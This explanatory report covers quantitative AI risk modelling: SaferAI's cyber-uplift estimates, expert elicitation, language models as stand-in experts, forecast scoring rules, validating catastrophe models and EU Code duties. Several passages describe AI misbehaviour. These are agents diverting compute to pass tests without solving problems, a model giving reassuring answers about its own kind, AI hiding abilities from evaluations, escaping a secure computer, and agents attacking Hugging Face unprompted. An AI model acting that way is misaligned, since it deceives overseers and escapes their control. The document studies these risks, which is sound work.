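The extra groups alone would raise the damage by $10 million, and so would the better software alone. Together they raise it by $25 million, because the new groups also use the better software.

The calculation leaves out what defenders do. If companies used AI to push the second step back down to 25%, the damage would be $30 million. SaferAI also leaves defenders' actions out of its risk models, because it thinks attackers will probably adopt AI faster. It also assumes that attackers can get around any safeguards built into the AI. Both assumptions raise the estimates.

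Deciding how finely to divide an attack into steps is hard. Small steps are easier to match with a test of AI ability, but experts may each imagine a different way of carrying them out, so their combined estimates may not describe any real attack. For state hackers, whose methods are often unknown, SaferAI used broad steps.

### The world without AI help

The baseline figures come from police and government data, security companies' reports and case studies. One expert reviewed each scenario. The evidence is poor for such a common crime, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

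One of the nine scenarios is ransomware, in which criminals lock a small company's data and demand payment. The modellers' best estimate of the chance that the criminals succeed at the step of running their software on the company's machines is 50%, with a range of 20% to 90%, and they note that their source material is weak. Two later steps have ranges of 25% to 90% and 75% to 95%. Multiplying the three lowest values gives about 4%, and multiplying the three highest gives 77%. The true values are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges, but the uncertainty is large even before the effect of AI is included.

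To check whether expert review catches mistakes, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer and rewrote the supporting reasons to match. They raised one probability from 50% to 85% and another from 70% to 90%, and lowered a third from 90% to 25%. The reviewer objected that the first two were too high and the third too low.

This is mildly encouraging, but the reviewer knew that some values might be false, and he called the two inflated ones only "a little high". He suggested replacing the 85% with perhaps 60%, which is still above the original figure. This may be anchoring, which Murray and colleagues list as one weakness of having experts review a finished baseline.

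### From hacking puzzles to probabilities

Nobody has measured how much more often criminals succeed with a particular AI system. SaferAI therefore looked at two dozen tests of AI hacking ability and chose two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, which researchers can rank by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people for finding them.

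The experts use these tests to estimate how likely a criminal group with a particular AI is to succeed at a given step, based on the hardest puzzle that the AI can reliably solve.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) had already tried this in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* for a single step, the creation and installation of malicious software in an attack on a large company. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. Cybersecurity experts then considered five Cybench puzzles, which had taken the fastest teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. They estimated that the AI systems of early 2025 would raise the chance to between 30% and 35%, and that an AI able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%. If the 25% in the invented example were replaced with 40% to 65%, between 3.2%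 and 5.2% of attacks would succeed.

The panel was small and had only 15 minutes for each puzzle. Seven experts answered every question, and the researchers threw out the answers of two people who had misunderstood the questions. The remaining experts still disagreed widely. They had to guess what else an AI that could solve a given puzzle could do, and how much of that ability would be useful against a company whose staff might notice the attack.

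### Asking experts in rounds

Structured elicitation is meant to get better estimates from experts than casual questioning would. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, learn what the others said and why, and then answer again. SaferAI used a variant called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", in which the group discusses the first answers but doesn't have to agree. For each number, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. This is supposed to reduce overconfidence.

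Expert elicitation is also slow. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts worked on only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies. That scenario has ten uncertain parts, and they had to judge each one at five levels of AI ability, which meant 50 best guesses, each with a range and a written reason. They then did a second round after a discussion led by superforecasters.

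Even with this structure, some answers were odd. One expert gave a value for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently after overlooking the baseline. Another gave the same value for a weak AI and a very strong one. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, since experts who know that informed colleagues disagree with them should perhaps be less certain. The correlation averaged 0.38, but it was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another.

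The experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no obvious limit.

### Weighting experts by their record

SaferAI gave all nine experts equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative in which experts first answer questions whose answers the organisers already know, such as how many ransomware attacks the police recorded in a given year. If an expert gives ranges with 90% confidence, about nine in ten of them should contain the right answer. Cooke's method scores experts on how well their ranges meet this standard and on how narrow the ranges are, since a wide enough range will contain almost any answer. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts who score too low on the first get no weight.

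Suppose three experts estimate that, with AI, 3%, 4% and 11% of attacks will succeed. The plain average is 6%. If 150 groups make 10 attempts each per year and each success does $1 million of damage, that means $90 million of damage a year. But on 20 test questions, the third expert's ranges missed the right answer 12 times, so that expert gets no weight. If the other two get 70% and 30%, the estimate becomes 0.70 × 3% + 0.30 × 4% = 3.3%, and the damage falls to about $50 million a year.

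The method has a fairly good record elsewhere. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, examined 33 studies from various fields. They used most of the test questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to check the results. On a score that combines accuracy and narrowness, panels weighted this way beat equally weighted ones in 26 of the 33 studies. The advantage came from narrower ranges, and equal weights did better on accuracy alone. Cooke invented the method, although the test procedure gave him little room to favour it.

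For AI, the main obstacle is finding suitable test questions. Murray and colleagues point out that no verifiable data connect a benchmark score with a change in attackers' success. An expert who knows last year's ransomware figures well may have no idea what an AI solving a benchmark task implies for next year's attacks. Experiments could help by comparing people who attempt a step of an attack with AI to people who attempt it without. But they are expensive, they cover only AI that already exists, and nobody can run a realistic one with state spies.

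### Turning answers into curves

The modellers next fit a curve to each expert's best guess and range. For a probability, they use the beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 100% and can be skewed in either direction. Two numbers, α and β, determine its shape. Its peak is at (α − 1) / (α + β − 2), and its mean is α / (α + β).

Suppose two experts both guess that 2% of attacks succeed. The first is quite unsure, and a beta distribution with α = 3 and β = 97 fits her answers. It peaks at 2%, but its mean is 3% because the true rate could be much further above 2% than below it. The second is surer, and a beta distribution with α = 21 and β = 981 fits his answers, with the same peak but a mean of 2.1%. If 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year and each success causes $1 million of damage, the expected damage is $30 million a year under her distribution and $21 million under his.

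Damage has no natural maximum, so the modellers use a related curve, the PERT distribution, which runs from a fitted minimum a to a fitted maximum b. If its peak is at m, its mean is (a + 4m + b) / 6. For an attack that most likely costs $0.5 million but could cost anything from $0.2 million to $4 million, the mean is $1.03 million. If the range narrows to $0.3 million to $0.8 million and the best guess stays the same, the mean falls to $0.52 million. An expert who becomes more certain can therefore halve the estimate of expected damage without changing their best guess.

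This approach can miss rare, very costly attacks. If 999 attacks cost $500,000 each and one costs $500 million, the average is about $1 million, and half of the total comes from a single attack that an expert might never think of. Murray and colleagues think they have probably underestimated the risk where such extreme attacks matter, and recommend modelling these attacks separately.

The Monte Carlo simulation then draws values from these curves. Each run uses only one expert's curves, so it avoids the main flaw of Froolow's shuffled survey, which mixed different people's answers.

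The simulation still treats the parts as unrelated within one expert's answers, but a crime that succeeds more often will probably attract more criminals. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it for later versions.

### Language models as stand-in experts

Nine scenarios need thousands of estimates, far more than nine people have time to give. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, such as a specialist who leads simulated attacks on large companies. SaferAI instructed the model to reason step by step and, to make its estimates more cautious, told it that it had been overconfident in the past. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible ones.

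Only the ransomware scenario has estimates from both human experts and the language model. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the parts are multiplied together. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were all 70% too low, the result would be 0.3³, or about a thirty-seventh, of the right figure, even if every probability were correct. The human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk was in places more than ten times the language model's.

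It isn't clear whether the language model's estimates or the human experts' are wrong. The model's answers expressed doubt that an AI that solves competition puzzles would be much use in real crimes, and some of the experts shared that doubt. But the model also sometimes predicted that attackers would get less help from an AI that could solve a hard task than from one that could solve only easier tasks, although its instructions specified that the stronger AI could do the easier tasks too. The human panel as a whole avoided this plain logical error.

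The five experts simulated by a language model agreed with each other more than the human experts did. This could be because the evidence favored one conclusion, but it seems at least as likely that the model overlooked the same things in all five roles.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether the language model was consistent. For AI systems with known scores on both Cybench and BountyBench, they asked the model to estimate the uplift from each test separately. The two estimates were always within 3.6 percentage points of each other. This is a useful check against random answers, but it would not detect an error that the model makes consistently.

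### Nine kinds of attack

The table shows how the AI systems available in October 2025 changed the expected yearly damage. Attacker grades run from 1 (amateurs) to 5 (the most capable states). The ransomware result for small companies is in the same direction whether people or the language model supplied the estimates.

| Attack | Attackers' grade | Expected damage, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
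| Phishing and email fraud | 1 | Higher (the largest increase) |
| Data theft with bought passwords | 2 | Higher |
| Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | 2 | Higher |
| Flooding a website to shut it down | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against small companies | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against large companies | 3 | Lower |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure | 4 | Higher |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure | 4 | Higher |
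| Espionage | 5 | Lower |

The best systems at the time could complete 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. The estimates were generally much higher for an AI that could complete all of them. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from more attackers, and in others it came mainly from attacks being more successful or more damaging. The number of attempts per attacker was never the biggest factor, partly because, in the language model's reasoning, criminals who attacked more often ran a greater risk of arrest.

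It would be surprising if AI really made spies and large-scale extortionists less dangerous. Murray and colleagues give two explanations for the estimated fall in risk. The language model predicted that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. It also tended to give narrower and more even ranges than the baseline, which can lower the mean even if the best guess stays the same, as in the half-million-dollar attack example. Part of the estimated fall therefore comes from how the modellers combined two sets of ranges. The same effect may have hidden some of the increase in the other scenarios.

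The largest increase, for phishing, also has a weakness, because phishing depends on deceiving people and neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests that. The language model had to infer an AI's skill at deception from its skill at hacking, although it could also use information from its training about AI-written emails.

The estimates became more uncertain as the assumed ability of the AI increased, with wider and flatter curves in almost every scenario. This makes sense, because nobody had yet seen criminals use an AI that could pass every test. In the human panel's results for ransomware, a few very high outcomes pulled the mean, which is the figure the modellers would report, above more than three quarters of the simulated results. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures and consider them more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which attacks to defend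 against first.

The comparisons depend on the choice of scenarios. SaferAI favoured kinds of attack that had happened before, and thought that completely new kinds would probably account for a fairly small part of the risk over the following year. About seven months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any criminal directing them. All nine scenarios begin with human attackers, so none could have included this attack, though one incident doesn't show that SaferAI was wrong about the size of the risk.

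### Asking AI about AI

Other researchers have asked language models about the danger from AI itself. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports a survey of 241 language models, whose median answer for existential risk was 10%. AI researchers' answers to the same question varied five times as much, with the middle 90% ranging from 0% to 70%. The paper also reports that 18% of the language models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. More of the models may have relied on such sources without mentioning them.

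Language models' estimates probably repeat human guesses to some extent, which makes them circular. A modeller who combines them with the researchers' estimate counts the same guesses twice. Worse, the next group of researchers may read that several AI systems gave a figure of 10% and move their own answers towards it.

Using many language models adds little information if their errors are correlated. If the errors of n forecasters have a pairwise correlation of r, the group provides as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, 241 language models are equivalent to 241 / 121, or about two, independent forecasters.

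Some findings don't look like simple repetition. Estimates rose with price, from about 7% for the cheapest language models to 13% for the most expensive, which are usually more capable. More reasoning hardly changed the best guess but raised the top of the range. Newer models' estimates were closer together than older models' but no higher. More capable models may assess the danger more accurately, perhaps because they have some information about their own abilities, or they may just be better at reproducing what worried experts have written. One way to tell these explanations apart would be to train a language model on text with all published estimates removed and then ask it the question.

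Economists have started to use such answers as inputs. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which companies give computing power to AI agents. Each agent can spend it on useful work or divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without solving the real problem. The more the agents divert, the greater the probability q of a disaster that leaves everyone with only a fraction ρ of their income. The expected share of income that people keep is

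1 − q + ρq.

If a disaster would halve incomes and has a 10% chance of happening, expected income is 95% of what it would be without the disaster. If the chance rises to 40%, expected income falls to 80%. Useful work is then worth less to the agent, but the agent's reward for passing the test is unchanged, so it diverts more computing power from useful work and makes the disaster more likely. Market prices counteract this effect, because useful AI work becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer. Depending on the numbers, the economy may settle at a low or high level of diversion.

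The outcome depends on factors such as how much an AI agent values the unauthorised task, which nobody has measured. Pinter asked leading language models for plausible estimates. Their central answers implied little diversion and little extra danger from the feedback "for now", but their pessimistic scenarios implied much greater losses. He presents this as a small exploratory exercise and says that measuring AI systems' preferences would need a careful statistical study.

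Caution is necessary when a language model supplies the numbers. Unlike a cybersecurity expert estimating what criminals will do, a language model estimating how often AI agents cheat is describing systems much like itself, and its developer has trained it in how to talk about them. Even if it is trying to be accurate, it may lack the information to answer correctly. If it had the kind of goals that the probability model is about, it would also have a reason to give a reassuring answer.

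### No baseline for loss of control

In the cyber models, AI changes the rate of something that already happens. An expert who knows that 100 groups are attacking companies can make a reasonable guess about whether AI will attract another 50. Experts have no equivalent starting point for loss of control over an AI. It can't happen in a world without AI, so the baseline is zero, and multiplying zero by any uplift still gives zero.

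The problem also arises with new kinds of cyber attack. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If no amateurs do this today, the number of attackers and the number of attempts are both zero, so experts have to invent absolute figures for a world with better AI instead of adjusting known ones.

Murray and colleagues nevertheless think the method can be extended to loss of control, which also involves an actor, a series of steps and a measurable harm. This is plausible for some steps. For example, hacking tests are relevant to whether an AI could break out of a secure computer if it tried.

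The method is much less plausible for estimating the number of attempts. Criminals attack companies for money, and police and security firms have watched them do it for decades. An AI's attempts to escape control would depend on its goals, which no test of hacking skill measures. An expert would have to estimate the number from general views about AI, the kind of judgement the method was supposed to replace. A yearly average of harm is also a sensible measure for ransomware, which strikes thousands of companies, but less so for a permanent loss of human control, which could happen only once.

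Tests may also underestimate what an AI can do, either because the developer didn't try hard enough to bring out its abilities or because the AI hid them. Such a mistake would lower the estimates in every risk model that uses the tests. Murray and colleagues expect that if modellers included the chance of such a mistake as a variable, it would affect the result more than any other number in the calculation.

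## Testing a model of an event that has never happened

Insurers can test a model of flood risk against flood records. If the model gives each of 100 towns a 1% chance of flooding every year, it predicts about 50 floods in 50 years, and a record of 200 would show that it is badly wrong. Validation normally means this kind of comparison. In the report on their 2026 workshop of 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues explain that models of AI catastrophe cannot be validated this way, because no such catastrophe has happened and the models are meant to estimate the risk before one does.

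A safe outcome would also do little to show which model is right, because humanity has only one history to observe, while the insurers had 5,000 town-years of evidence. Suppose one model puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and a reader considers the two equally credible. If 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, she should still give the first model a 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) = 48% chance of being right, down from 50%.

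Because the event has never happened, many people trust the long-run estimates of forecasters with good track records on questions that are already settled.

### How forecasters are scored

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, and lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecast scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if it rains and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it doesn't, and higher is better.

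Both scores are "proper", which means that forecasters do best on average by stating the true probability. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, give a short proof. If the true probability is q and the forecaster says p, the average logarithmic score is

q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

The slope of the expected logarithmic score with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p equals q. A similar calculation gives the same result for the Brier score.

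The Brier and logarithmic scores treat small probabilities very differently. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.1%, close to what one estimate gave for a sizeable earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck. A forecast of zero gets a better average Brier score than a forecast of 0.3%, because zero is nearer to 0.1%. *The problem with the Brier score* argues that most people would call the forecast of zero a failure and the small positive one a reasonable attempt. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero to an event that then happens scores minus infinity, which no later forecasts can offset.

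### A hundred million forecasts

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that neither the logarithmic score nor the Brier score can be used to detect a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives 1% to an event with a one-in-a-million chance. They estimate that a 95% chance of F outscoring G would require about a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score.

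The reasoning is short. Call G's minimum ε, so that ε = 0.01.

1. F and G behave differently only on events less likely than ε, which make up a fraction ε of the total.
2. On those events, F's average advantage is proportional to ε under the logarithmic score and to ε² under the Brier score.
3. Spread over all the events, the advantage is therefore proportional to ε² or ε³.
4. Luck matters far more than this. The scores have a variance of about 0.1, so the average of N scores typically strays from its expected value by √(0.1/N).
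5. For luck to be smaller than F's advantage, N has to be around 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁶, which is 10⁸ or 10¹².

This leaves out the constants. F's advantage is about ε²/4 under the logarithmic score and ε³/3 under the Brier score, and a full calculation gives about two billion forecasts for the first and two trillion for the second. On its own assumptions, the argument is therefore even stronger than Narayanan and Kapoor claim.

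However, this result depends mostly on the assumption that F and G answer different questions. F may then look worse only because several of F's 60% events didn't happen, and it takes an enormous number of forecasts for such luck to even out. If F and G answered the same questions, as forecasters in tournaments usually do, they would get identical scores on every event with a probability of 1% or more, and the luck on those events would cancel.

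Serafini and colleagues give the formulas for this case. If the gap between two forecasters' scores is Δ₁ when the event happens and Δ₀ when it doesn't, its mean is Δ₀ + q(Δ₁ − Δ₀) and its variance is q(1 − q)(Δ₁ − Δ₀)². Applying them to F and G reduces the number of forecasts to roughly 110,000 under the logarithmic score and 80,000 under the Brier score. Only about 1% of those questions concern events below G's minimum, and the rest contribute nothing. A tournament made up entirely of such rare events could probably tell F from G with about a thousand questions. (This is approximate, since only about five of the events would happen.)

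Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. If G gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. The essay's claim that the overestimation of rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong. But distinguishing one in 10,000 from one in a million in the same way would take about 30,000 events, more than any tournament has included so far.

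The harder problem is finding questions that concern rare events, resolve within a few years, and are enough like questions about an AI catastrophe that skill at answering them carries over. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), defending the research on superforecasters, say that its purpose was to help intelligence analysts, not to assess extreme risks, and that this required questions with quick answers.

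The limited evidence on carry-over is discouraging. Thirty-eight questions from the 2022 tournament have resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on them and their estimates of long-term risks. Accuracy so far therefore gives no reason to trust either the worried or the sceptical forecasters more. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

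Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that the logarithmic score encourages exaggeration. Underestimating a rare risk can lower a forecaster's score far more than overestimating it, so they think anyone with a wide range in mind should report its upper end to score well. They state more precisely in a footnote that the score rewards reporting the mean. If Ana considers 1% and 0.01% equally likely to be the right figure, her mean is 0.505%, which is much nearer the top of her range. The mean is also the probability she should act on, for the same reason that it was the right summary of the simulated chains, so reporting it doesn't exaggerate the risk.

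### The chance that the argument is flawed

A different approach is to accept that nobody can check the model's answer and to ask how often arguments of that quality turn out to be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, begin with a safety report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The report has really given the chance of catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, the figure a reader wants is

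P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, a mistake in the report would be a far more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident. The same formula was used in the earlier example, where a 1% chance of error raised a model's estimate from one in a million to about one in 10,000.

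Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways an argument can fail: the background theory may be inadequate, the model built from it may leave something out, or the calculations may be wrong. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats rock. The American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954 was a failure of modelling. Its designers understood the physics but neglected a reaction involving lithium-7, and the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. As for calculation errors, hospitals get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors, and audits of working spreadsheets find errors in around 88% of them.

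A good test case comes from physics. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, an influential analysis put the chance that it would produce a planet-destroying form of matter below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake was 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk.

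The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in its safety case. The case treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence that such disasters are rare, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to notice. When they corrected for this, they got an upper limit on the risk of less than one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the earlier limit. An unsound argument can still have a reassuring conclusion that is true, so the probability of disaster if the argument is unsound, P(X, given not A), may be very small even when the probability that it is unsound, P(not A), isn't.

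None of this makes extremely low figures believable. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had analysed the safety of a later collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. An error in the reasoning is dozens of orders of magnitude more likely than that.

### When the correction lowers the estimate

Correcting a tiny estimate almost always raises it, because practically any figure for the flawed case will be higher than one in a billion. Published estimates for AI are usually nowhere near that small. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) describes them as "very far from tiny", and for high estimates the correction can work in the other direction. Suppose a model puts the chance of catastrophe at 50%, there is a 30% chance that the model is unsound, and the risk in that case is 5%. Then

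0.50 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.365,

or 36.5%.

The correction always moves the estimate towards what the forecaster would believe without the model, so it can raise or lower Carlsmith's 5.1%. If there is a 30% chance that his chain is unsound, the estimate becomes 9.6% for a forecaster who would otherwise say 20%, and 3.9% for one who would otherwise say 1%.

Ord and colleagues thought the correction hardly mattered for moderate estimates, and might change 10% to 10.001%. That is reasonable for a careful physics argument with a small chance of error, but much less so for AI. The models in earlier sections included an "or" gate where only an "and" gate made sense, and a chain that one reviewer wanted to invert. The workshop participants couldn't agree on which kind of diagram suits which risk. A 30% chance that such a model is seriously flawed seems, if anything, too low.

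Both extra inputs are also judgements. P(X, given not A) is especially awkward because it is the probability of an AI catastrophe once the model is set aside, which is very nearly the gut estimate the model was supposed to replace.

A possible flaw in the model matters more when the model gives a very low risk. If the model that gives 50% has a 10% to 60% chance of being flawed, and the risk in that case is 1% to 20%, the corrected figure stays between 21% and 47%. If the model that gives one in a million has a 0.1% to 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk in that case is 0.01% to 10%, the corrected figure can be anything from about one in a million to one in a hundred, and the model contributes almost nothing to it. The formula can't establish what the risk from AI is, but it gives a good reason to ignore anyone who claims to have calculated that the risk is negligible.

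Ord and colleagues admit that their own argument might be flawed too. They reply that even if the chance of this were 90%, the risk reported as one in a billion would become about one in ten million, a hundred times higher.

Their main remedy is a second argument that doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. The analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider uses several arguments like this. The first is that any microscopic black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would have to lose their electric charge quickly for those made in a collider to be dangerous while those made naturally by cosmic rays are harmless, and physicists don't expect that. Even if they did, black holes able to swallow the Earth quickly would already have destroyed white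 dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Nobody has yet produced a set of arguments about AI risk that back each other up in this way.

### Changing the inputs

The workshop participants looked for tests that don't need a catastrophe. The simplest is sensitivity analysis, which varies one input at a time and records how much the result changes. In Carlsmith's chain, moving the sixth premise, which he puts at 95%, between 90% and 100% changes the result only from 4.9% to 5.4%. Moving the third premise, on how hard safe systems are to build, from 10% to 80% changes the result from 1.3% to 10.3%. Time for improving the model would therefore be better spent on the third premise.

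Jackson and colleagues see two uses for varying a model's inputs. It shows which inputs barely affect the answer and so needn't be accurate, and an answer that varies widely across plausible inputs is a reason not to quote a single figure. For example, dropping the most extreme answers from Froolow's survey raised its headline risk from 1.6% to about 7%. But the analyst chooses the ranges, and a narrow range can make an important input look unimportant. The method also can't vary something that isn't in the model.

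Varying one input at a time also gives an incomplete picture when inputs multiply. Ana's 2% came from a 40% chance of AGI and a 5% chance of extinction if it arrives. A more pessimistic forecaster says 80% and 20%, for a total of 16%. How much of the 14-point gap is due to each input depends on which is changed first. Changing AGI first takes Ana from 2% to 4%, and changing the danger then takes her to 16%, so AGI accounts for 2 points and the danger for 12. In the other order, AGI accounts for 8 points and the danger for 6. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages over the possible orders and gives 5 points to AGI and 9 to the danger.

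With many inputs, this produces a ranking of which ones matter most. The workshop proposal is to check whether the ranking stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. If the difficulty of alignment is the biggest influence with one panel's answers and the smallest with another's, the model isn't a reliable guide to the main sources of risk. A stable ranking shows little more than that the model is coherent, since a model based on a false theory could also pass this test.

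### Smaller incidents and single steps

A model that predicts disasters of every size can at least be checked on the small ones. Ord and colleagues recommend this, and workshop participants discussed it as backtesting, which compares a model's predictions with past data. If a model of AI-assisted crime predicts 20 incidents a year above $1 million and the records show 40, either the model or the records are wrong.

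It will often be hard to tell how much AI contributed to the damage from cyberattacks. Sources disagree widely about how much damage an attack did, and databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI helped, even when other sources confirm that it did. Attacks made without AI are also getting harder to identify, so the baseline for comparison is disappearing.

A good fit to small incidents is weak evidence that a model is right about large ones. If a reasonable forecast of some quantity, such as yearly damage, is mixed with a far more alarming one that has a weight of one in a billion, the mixture is practically as alarming as the second forecast far enough into the extremes, because the first gives such disasters almost no probability. Yet the mixture's average score is almost the same as the original's, and *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer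 and Strokorb, 2019) proves that this is true of every proper score. Two models can therefore do equally well on all the data anyone is likely to collect and still differ enormously about the worst cases. To justify extrapolating from small accidents to a takeover, we would need a reason to think they have the same causes.

Testing one link of the model at a time avoids part of this problem. In an uplift study, researchers give some novice hackers access to an AI system, give others none, and set both groups the same challenge. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the result with the risk model's estimate before feeding it into the model, because a model can't fail a test on data already used to adjust it.

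Such a trial can reveal a bad guess, but it isn't very precise. Suppose a model assumes that AI raises the success rate at one step from 25% to 40%, and a trial with 100 people in each group finds the same rates. The 95% interval for the improvement still runs from about 2 to 28 percentage points. If the estimates for six steps each pass such a check but are 20% too high, their product is about three times too high. The trial also covers only today's AI, under experimental conditions, on steps that researchers can safely stage.

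The participants thought it more practical to list every assumption in a model, along with the evidence for it and the builders' confidence in it. A new attack method or a much more capable AI system would then prompt a review of the assumptions it affects. For example, SaferAI's cyber models assume that attackers will adopt AI faster than defenders, and somebody could check that assumption every year. This keeps a model up to date, though it won't reveal assumptions that nobody realized they were making.

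### Several models at once

Many participants expected the field to need several models with different structures, as climate science and epidemiology do. Weather forecasters combine their models by Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that have predicted well. In a simplified version, suppose two equally weighted models put the chance of rain tomorrow at 80% and 40%. If it rains, their weights become two thirds and one third. After a few months, the weights reflect real skill, and the combined forecasts are better calibrated and give narrower ranges than the raw collection of models.

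AI risk models can't be checked against outcomes the way weather forecasts can, so there is no track record to use in weighting them. If three models give probabilities of 2%, 10% and 40%, equal weights produce an average of 17.3%, while weights of 60%, 30% and 10% produce 8.2%. Someone has to choose the weights, and will probably know which answer each choice produces.

Comparing a group of models may be more useful than averaging them. A disagreement can show which structural choice matters, as it did when Soares's list of conditions for survival implied a risk about 15 times Carlsmith's. Jackson and colleagues think agreement should raise confidence, but that depends on how independently people built the models. Froolow's survey and the Analytica model both use steps taken from Carlsmith's premises, so if those premises omit an important route to disaster, all three omit it.

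The workshop's most hopeful suggestion is that models which disagree about the size of a risk may still agree about which safeguard is best, and that this agreement could matter more to a decision-maker than accuracy. It is worth looking for, but some of it will be automatic. In any model that multiplies the chance of AGI by the danger it poses, halving the danger reduces the risk more than cutting the chance of AGI by a quarter, whatever the original numbers. Two such models will rank these safeguards identically even if both are nonsense. The ranking also can't show whether the best safeguard is worth adopting, because halving the risk removes one percentage point if the risk is 2% and 20 points if it is 40%.

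## Using the estimates in law and policy

The European Union and California already require AI companies to assess catastrophic risks, and the EU's rules call for estimates of probability. Nobody can yet validate a model of AI catastrophe, but the accuracy an estimate needs depends on how a government uses it. A figure too rough to justify approving a new AI system may still be good enough for choosing between two safeguards.

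### What the EU's Code requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies can meet the duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted, or by showing that they comply another way.

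Under the Code, a company lists the systemic risks of its model and writes scenarios for each one. It then models each risk with "at least state-of-the-art" methods and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable, allowing a safety margin for mistakes. It also sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies that judgment and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

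In principle, this is much of what Cowen asked for, but the Code doesn't settle the hardest parts. Jackson and colleagues point out that it doesn't define "state of the art" for risk modelling, and that experts don't agree on what it is. A company may also give its estimates in words, such as "moderate", or "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high", instead of percentages and sums in euros.

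The Code also doesn't set a maximum probability. Companies choose their own limits, which must normally be based on what a model can do and may also be based on its estimated risk. A company could therefore describe a probability as "unlikely" and set its limit by the score on a hacking test. It would still have to consider the estimate when deciding whether to proceed, but the Code doesn't specify how much weight to give it.

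The Code is more specific about dates. Companies must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached, and explain their assumptions. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. These forecasts have the advantage that people can check them within a few years.

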